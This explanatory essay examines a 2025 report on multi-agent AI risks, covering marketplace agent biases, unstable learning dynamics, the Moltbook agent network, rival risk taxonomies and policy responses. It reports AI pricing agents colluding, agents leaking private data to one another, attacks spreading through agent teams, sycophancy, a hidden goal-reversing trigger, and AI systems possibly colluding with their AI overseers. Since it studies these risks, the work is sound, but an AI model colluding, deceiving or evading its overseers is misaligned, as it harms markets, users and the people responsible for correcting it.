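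All the models strongly favoured the first offer, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. This gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first suitable offer may be reasonable for one customer in a hurry, but if nearly every customer's agent does it, a restaurant gains more by answering faster than by cooking better or charging less. Testing a single purchase wouldn't reveal this effect on the market.

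Bansal and colleagues did not let the businesses learn or adapt, so the simulation shows that the incentive exists, but not whether businesses would act on it. The customers, menus and prices were also artificial, and newer models may compare offers more carefully.

### Learners that never settle

Several learning agents can end up in cycles because each one's surroundings change whenever another learns something.

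Suppose a marketplace uses one agent to inspect a seller, and the seller's agent decides how often to cheat. Let *x* be how far inspections are above their equilibrium level, and let *y* be the same for cheating. The inspector checks more when cheating is high, and the seller cheats less when inspections are frequent. If both adjust at the same rate η after each round, then

new *x* = *x* + η*y*, and new *y* = *y* − η*x*.

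The squared distance from equilibrium, *x*² + *y*², is multiplied by 1 + η² in each round, so it grows however small the steps are. Frequent inspections discourage cheating, the inspector then inspects less, and cheating rises again. The swings get larger until an agent reaches a limit, such as inspecting every sale. If the seller never changed its behaviour, the inspector would move to the best level of inspection for that seller and stay there. Testing either agent against a fixed opponent would thus suggest that it works well.

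Hammond and colleagues cite a similar problem in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. This design is meant to make it best for bidders to bid what the item is worth to them. But automated bidders that learn from one another can fail to settle on those bids, and the auction then loses this property. Learning agents do sometimes settle, as the pricing programs in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues eventually did.

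In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. If a difference doubles in every round, an error of one part in a million grows as large as the quantity itself after 20 rounds. Theoretical work suggests that chaos can become the norm as the number of learning agents rises. That work concerns small, abstract games and simple learning rules. Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems of early 2025.

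Feedback loops can cause trouble even if the agents don't learn. Suppose each 1% fall in a share price triggers automatic sales that push the price down by another 0.5%. Those sales trigger more sales, and an initial fall of 1% grows to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2%. If the sales push the price down by 0.9% instead, the total fall is 10%. Selling when prices drop can be a sensible rule for one program, so testing that program alone would not reveal the problem.

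On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, in an event known as the flash crash. Trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs, which trade much faster than people can, made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it.

The 2010 flash crash is the strongest real-world case in this part of the 2025 report because it involved large sums of money. It shows that fast automated agents can worsen a market disturbance before people can react. But the trading programs involved were far simpler than today's agents, so the crash is weak evidence of how language models would behave in a similar market.

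During the 2010 flash crash, a temporary halt in trading gave people time to respond. Hammond and colleagues suggest pausing groups of AI agents in a similar way, or automatically returning them to earlier strategies when their behaviour leaves a safe range. In the most important systems, regulators might also limit how often agents learn and how much they may change at once.

### More agents to attack

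More agents give an attacker more targets. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Using copies of one well-tested model may lower the chance that any agent is vulnerable, but an attacker who finds one weakness can then exploit it in every copy. Diversity among agents protects against shared errors, but it also makes it more likely that at least one agent is vulnerable.

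Hammond and colleagues cite laboratory demonstrations that attacks can spread between agents and that several models together can cause harm that none would cause alone. To the best of their knowledge, security tests in early 2025 covered only individual systems. A group of agents also makes it harder to find where a breach began and who is responsible.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, some businesses tried to attract customers' agents with manipulative descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted them almost completely, while GPT-4o and two smaller open models were often fooled. In a market with a mix of models, dishonest sellers could therefore profit from the weaker agents even if the best ones ignored them.

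### Could a group have goals of its own?

Emergent agency occurs when a group of AI agents has abilities or goals that no individual agent has, much as a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. For example, a program that acts without looking ahead and one that only evaluates results can together make long-term plans. As for goals, the moderation bots on a social network might together shift users' political views, although each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts.

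Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to such a group if doing so helps to predict its behaviour, without assuming that the group would have a mind. Testing one member can't reveal a goal that only the group as a whole has, and methods for examining the inside of one neural network may not work when the goal depends on interactions between many networks.

Hammond and colleagues call discussion of this subject "necessarily quite speculative" and offer no case study of it. Their closest example is a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central control. The robots showed a collective ability, but they were not advanced AI or obviously dangerous.

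Later theoretical work includes *Institutional AI*, which builds on Google DeepMind's idea of a "patchwork" path to artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-level abilities. On this path, many specialised agents working together would have a general ability that no single agent had. This possibility is a reason to monitor groups of agents, but it isn't evidence that such a group exists.

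### A social network for agents

In early 2026 many people believed they were seeing something like this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, but only agents are supposed to post. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion based on crustaceans, published manifestos against humanity and started inventing a private language.

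Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of this the agents had done without human prompting. Software wakes most Moltbook agents on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, to read and perhaps post, but a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average length. A ratio below 0.5 means regular posting and suggests an autonomous agent, while a ratio above 1 suggests human prompting.

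Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted irregularly, and the rest fell in between. Li traced six of the most widely shared phenomena to their origins and found that none had clearly begun with an autonomous agent. Four started with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the platform's design had encouraged one, and the evidence for the last was mixed. Four accounts produced about 32% of comments before the platform intervened and 0.5% afterward.

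Timing is imperfect evidence of human involvement, because an agent can also post irregularly if its server fails or if it finds little to respond to. Li's other possible signs, such as promotional language, showed no link with irregular posting. Better support for the method comes from a 44-hour shutdown after a security breach, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of those who posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, far above their usual share. Li's results undermine the best-known examples of collective behaviour on Moltbook, but they don't rule it out.

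De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until 6 October and counted about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that. The site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each.

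De Marzo and colleagues found several patterns on Moltbook that are familiar from human social networks. A few posts attracted most of the comments, and interest faded at a similar rate, with a ten-hour-old post receiving new comments at roughly a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. But upvotes rose more slowly with comments than they do on Reddit, where a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it gets only about six times as many. Long discussions also differed, because most agents replied to the original post and few replied to one another.

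These patterns can arise in a group that has no goals of its own. Moltbook copied Reddit's design, and a feed that can rank popular posts higher will concentrate attention on a few of them no matter who is reading. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) therefore leaves open whether the agents have an unfamiliar kind of social life or are producing a shallow imitation of human conversation.

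In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found stronger signs of social influence among 148,000 agents during the first month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of the communities they posted in and enforced those norms on others. If this holds without human prompting, agents can develop some of the informal institutions that Dafoe and colleagues wanted researchers to build. It would also mean that an agent may behave differently than it did in a test once it joins a community that rewards something else.

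## Why the later document lists risks instead of capabilities

Hammond and colleagues say they organized the 2025 report around risks because they wanted to identify specific mechanisms that could cause harm, rather than only list open research problems. They call multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied" and hope the report will complement earlier work on the opportunities.

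This explains what the authors wanted to add, but not why a foundation set up to promote cooperative skill chose a list of risks for its first technical report. There are at least five possible explanations, and each implies a prediction that can be checked against documents and grants.

| Possible explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| General progress in AI supplied part of the 2020 list | Goals that language models have met lose priority, and the others remain goals |
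| Research on mixed motives did not carry over to language models | Researchers and funders turn away from it |
| Agents in use began to fail | The list of risks comes after the failures and relies on them |
| Governments and safety funders ask about risks | Documents for these readers list risks, while documents for researchers still list capabilities |
| Researchers came to fear that cooperative skill also serves coercion and collusion | The same people become less willing to build it |

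### Skills that came with general progress

Language models gave agents a common language without any help from cooperative AI research, and the Cooperative AI Foundation now gives less priority to work on agents that share a goal. *Research Grants 2025*, the foundation's call for proposals that closed a month before the 2025 report appeared, warns that such work is significantly less likely to score well. It also lists coordination between self-driving cars as an example of too narrow an application, although such cars were the first extended example in the 2020 agenda. But the foundation's stated reason is that the most important failures occur when goals differ. That would be true even if language models had never learned to communicate, so the call is only weak evidence that language models explain the shift from capabilities to risks.

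In 2021, Dafoe and his co-authors argued in *Nature* that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other research. He had softened his position by February 2025, when he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that almost any way of developing AI should produce some cooperative skill. He still wants people to work on it directly, so that agents have more of it by the time they become powerful.

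Dafoe describes a "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", which holds that AI with broad human-level abilities would cooperate well enough to solve the world's coordination problems by itself, so nobody would need to work on cooperation separately. He attributes views of this kind to Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who both write about the long-term effects of AI.

Dafoe doubts the hypothesis because AI agents may find each other harder to read than people do. Suppose a company worth €100 million can bet everything on a coin toss and end up with nothing or €200 million. Most people would refuse, but an AI that cared only about average wealth would be indifferent, since the average is still €100 million. A negotiator who expected the AI to be as cautious as a person would misjudge it. Letting another agent inspect the AI's inner workings might not help either, because a hidden trigger could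 reverse its goals and be very hard to find.

General progress in AI can explain why communication and simple coordination lost priority, but not why the treatment of commitment and institutions changed. Language models provided neither, so both should have remained goals. Instead, the 2025 report lists commitment as a risk factor and no longer gives institutions their own chapter.

### Research that began with small learning agents

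Hammond and colleagues found in February 2025 that methods such as opponent shaping had not yet carried over to language models. If this discouraged researchers, the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants should show it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 grants in December 2024. Most were for developing or measuring a capability from the 2020 agenda, and none was mainly about collusion. The foundation gave $500,000 to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that studies the game theory of cooperation between machines. It also paid for a 2023 contest in which 117 teams submitted agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Only three of the grants mention language models, and all three began in 2023 or later.

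Six of the 12 grants went to teams that included a future author of the 2025 report. These people were doing capability research while the report was being prepared, so they had evidently not abandoned it, but the kind of agent they studied changed. For the 2025 grants, the foundation asks applicants in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* to justify applying their results to more advanced agents.

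Hammond and colleagues also responded to the lack of transfer by asking for more of the same research. One of their main recommendations is to scale up methods that let agents reward each other for cooperating, so that these methods work with the best current models. Researchers have a reason to improve a method that has not yet worked on new systems, but this does not by itself lead them to list risks.

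### A list that came before the failures

Hammond and colleagues had settled on most of the report's structure by 9 December 2023, when Hammond presented an outline at a workshop on AI safety. The outline already contained the three failures, though it still partly called conflict "cooperation failures". Seven of its eight risk factors were close to those in the final report. The eighth was problems with training data, which the final report discusses under selection pressures. Hammond told the audience that few systems made up of many advanced agents existed yet.

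The structure therefore came more than a year before language-model agents entered general use. The report's main real-world cases also predate the 2020 agenda or are about as old. The flash crash happened in 2010, German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing software in 2017, and Perimeter dates from the Cold War. Dafoe and colleagues could have built a list of risks around the same cases.

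Experiments with language models made the 2025 report more concrete, but its authors were preparing for failures they expected. When the foundation published the report, it said that most of these failures had not yet emerged.

### Documents for governments and safety funders

The 2025 report grew out of talks with the British government's AI safety team. In his December 2023 talk, Hammond said he and his colleagues were about to propose tests of multi-agent safety to the institute the government was then setting up. A government deciding what to test or regulate needs to know what could go wrong, so a list of risks is more useful to it than a list of missing capabilities.

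The foundation issued a call for grants, addressed to researchers, at almost the same time as the report. Its two top priorities are to understand and evaluate agents' "cooperation-relevant" capabilities (what they can do) and their propensities (what they tend to do). Caltech's page of funding opportunities lists other areas, including incentives for cooperation, AI that helps people cooperate, and collusion. The foundation therefore published a list of risks for both researchers and policymakers while asking researchers mainly to study capabilities.

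Later funding also focused on risks. On 11 June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, supported by Google's charitable arm. *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* describes the fund's purpose as understanding, evaluating and controlling risks from large populations of agents with different owners. It names the 2025 report as one of three papers that inspired the fund, and lists the 2020 agenda among the earlier work those papers build on.

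The four research areas are closer to the 2020 agenda than the fund's name suggests. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) lists them as realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for agents, and oversight. The infrastructure work would test protocols for identity, reputation and commitment, which Dafoe and colleagues discussed in 2020 as commitment devices and institutions. A researcher can therefore do much the same work under either description.

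The timing shows that the authors had a government in mind early on, but not that they chose to list risks to please it. They may have approached the government because they were already worried about those risks.

### Skills that also help extortionists and cartels

The fear that cooperative skill can do harm predates the 2025 report, as Dafoe and colleagues wrote a section on it in 2020. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges the danger on its mission page and favours "differential progress", meaning research that advances beneficial skills more than skills that are just as useful for harm. This policy probably dates from the foundation's early years, because the page still describes the foundation as new and its first seminars as planned.

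Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that collusion between AI systems and their AI overseers was probably one of the biggest downsides of cooperative AI research. He also said that AI agents might cooperate so much better with each other than with people that people would be left out.

Dafoe still supports the research. He thinks it "probably true" that a broad increase in cooperative skill does more good than harm, and he considers global coordination too important to neglect. He contrasts this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are more wary of AI with strong social skills. In their view, people would be safer with an AI that was brilliant at materials science but socially naive, because it would be less able to outwit them. Dafoe replies that rapid technological change will itself cause disruption, and that people will need help cooperating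 to cope with it.

The concern has affected which capability research gets funded. The Cooperative AI Foundation's guidance favours definitions and measurements that separate desirable uses of a skill from harmful ones. In 2025 the foundation gave its first early-career grant, 639,830 Swedish kronor, to Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to measure the capabilities that let AI systems coerce others. According to the project's summary, some of these capabilities are also essential for cooperation.

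### Two documents are not a trend

The intended readers best explain why the 2025 report took the form of a list. Two other explanations account for some of its contents: general progress made a shared language less urgent, and fear of harmful cooperation led the report to cover collusion at greater length. But all five explanations assume that the field changed, and that can't be established from two documents with different lead authors and purposes.

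Lists of multi-agent failures already existed when Dafoe and colleagues wrote the 2020 agenda. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by David Manheim as the most similar to their own. Manheim traces failures among several AI systems to over-optimisation, in which a system pursues its target so hard that its behaviour departs from what its designers intended. This can happen, for example, when conditions change or the system measures its success inaccurately. Hammond and colleagues found this explanation useful for some of their risk factors but not all.

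In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger examined catastrophic risks that arise when people delegate decisions to AI systems. Hammond and colleagues cite their work, along with Manheim's and the 2020 agenda, for the point that agents can serve their owners faithfully and still end up in conflict. Jeffrey Mogul wrote about failures that emerge when computer systems interact in a 2006 paper.

Capability research also continued after February 2025. Piche and colleagues trained language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit, and Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts, mediators and reputation systems. The field therefore studied both capabilities and risks in 2020 and still does, and the clearest change is in what one foundation chose to publish under its own name.

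A better test would be to sort many papers from each year by whether they mainly propose a capability or describe a failure. Each group would also need to be counted as a share of all AI safety research, which grew quickly over the same period.

### Gaps in the 2025 taxonomy

A classification of risks should help people recognise a problem and choose a response. Dividing risks into the three failures does this well when the agents' goals are clear. A shared convention may be enough for two agents that want the same outcome, but it won't stop a cartel.

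Agents' goals are often unclear. In Yadav and colleagues' game, for example, agents withheld information that was free to share. A developer who saw only the poor result could not tell whether it was miscoordination or conflict.

Some harms fit none of the three failures. Hammond and colleagues label the 2010 flash crash with two risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, but with none of the failures. They also use only risk factors to label their experiment in which news articles lost facts as a model rewrote them. They explain that some harms come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than their goals, and they cover these under the risk factors. The risk factors are therefore causes of failure in some cases and the only description of the harm in others.

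The risk factors also overlap, as the 2025 report acknowledges, so two researchers who sorted the same hundred incidents could report quite different numbers for each factor.

The 2025 report does not rank the risks by likelihood or severity, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether to examine pricing programs or military agents first. Hammond and colleagues write that assessing likelihood and severity will require new evaluation methods. Leaving out a ranking was reasonable in early 2025, when few multi-agent systems existed and a ranking would have been mostly guesswork. The lack of one matters more now that many people use agents.

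The report's neglect of benefits causes a similar problem for regulators, who have to weigh benefits against risks. For example, letting two delivery companies' agents exchange data may help the companies avoid wasted journeys, but it may also help them fix prices. The report covers mainly risks such as price fixing.

### Rival taxonomies

Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure from records of agents at work, so they can say how often each kind occurs. But their list covers teams of agents that work on one task, and leaves out cartels and disputes between owners.

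In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) sort risks by the number of agents involved. Micro-level risks arise among roughly two to five agents, for example when one agent passes a harmful instruction to the next. Meso-level risks arise among dozens or hundreds, and macro-level risks affect a whole system. Bisconti and colleagues expect a group's stability to depend on which agents communicate with each other, how hard it is to follow their reasoning, and how far their goals drift apart.

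They also propose ways to measure these things, such as the time an error takes to reach half of the agents. If the number of misled agents doubles each round, an error that starts with one agent reaches half of a population of 1,000 in nine rounds, because 2⁹ is 512. A developer could use this measure to compare two networks before deploying either.

Sorting by scale works less well for failures that depend on goals. According to a summary in *Institutional AI*, the classification puts conflict and collusion at the macro level. But two delivery companies are enough for a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Calvano and colleagues observed collusion between two pricing programs. The micro level includes sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. Researchers can observe this in a single model, although Bisconti and colleagues define their subject as risks that tests of single models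 cannot reveal. They call the taxonomy preliminary and have yet to test it.

*Institutional AI*, from the same research group, keeps the three failures of the 2025 report but treats miscoordination as different in kind from conflict and collusion. It proposes to reduce conflict and collusion by making the penalty for breaking a norm larger than the most any agent could gain by breaking it. No agent then gains by departing alone from the outcome that is best for the group, so that outcome becomes an equilibrium.

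The Stag Hunt shows why this rule doesn't solve miscoordination. The best outcome, in which both hunters hunt stag, is already an equilibrium, so the rule requires no penalty, yet both may still hunt hare. They need a way to reassure each other that they will hunt stag, which supports the paper's decision to treat miscoordination separately.

### Tests of groups of agents

Hammond and colleagues put evaluation first among their recommendations. They asked for tests of cooperative and dangerous capabilities in groups of AI agents, for open-ended simulations, and for studies of how well such tests match real use.

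Much of the first request has now been met. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 safety tests for AI agents in 2026 and found that nine deal mainly with multi-agent risks, more than for any of the other nine types of risk they considered. Eight of the nine date from 2025 or 2026. The timing doesn't prove that the 2025 report prompted them, because the total number of agent safety tests also grew, from two in 2023 to 40 by early 2026.

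Some of these tests confirm that checking one agent, or only the final output, is not enough. In one, checking only the final outputs missed 41.7% of privacy violations, because agents had leaked private information in messages to each other. In another, attacks on a set of coding tasks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a team with a central coordinator.

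Three of the nine tests are mainly about collusion, four are about attacks that use or target agents in a group, and two are about leaks of private information. Li and colleagues found no test of how one agent's failure spreads through a chain of others. They left out tests that measure only how well agents perform, so experiments on cooperation such as GovSim are not among the nine.

All nine tests run in closed simulations that give agents a limited set of tools. Six measure only safety, so an agent could do well on them by refusing to do anything useful. Li and colleagues also report that nobody has checked the results of agent safety tests against records of real incidents, so the last of the 2025 report's requests remains unmet.

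### Use by laboratories and governments

Google DeepMind's part in the $10 million fund is the clearest sign of interest from a leading laboratory. The company's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) presents the fund as a step beyond a decade of work on individual models. But the money goes to outside researchers, so the fund doesn't show that the company uses the 2025 categories to test its own agents.

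In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published *New Memo*, a non-binding policy memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Its proposals are standard identifiers for agents, tests of how agents behave together, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability rules and insurance. The 2025 report already included identifiers, multi-agent tests and liability. Joel Leibo, who co-wrote both the 2020 agenda and the 2025 report, commented on drafts of the memo.

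The International AI Safety Report, which summarises the science for governments, uses broader categories. Its main groups of harm are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026*. Collusion between pricing agents could count as a malfunction if one looks at the agents, or as a systemic risk if one looks at the market.

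Australia has examined the subject in the most depth. It first supported guidance by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, for companies that control all the agents they use. According to the Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*, agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. In August 2026 the government turned to agents with different owners. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) offers a framework for failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

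The Australian report's examples include errors that grow as agents pass them on, and agents that collude without being told to. The 2025 report includes both, though two groups studying the same systems could easily arrive at them independently. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources adds that none of the failures is entirely new. In its view, agents make them happen faster and on a larger scale, and leave people fewer chances to step in before the damage grows.
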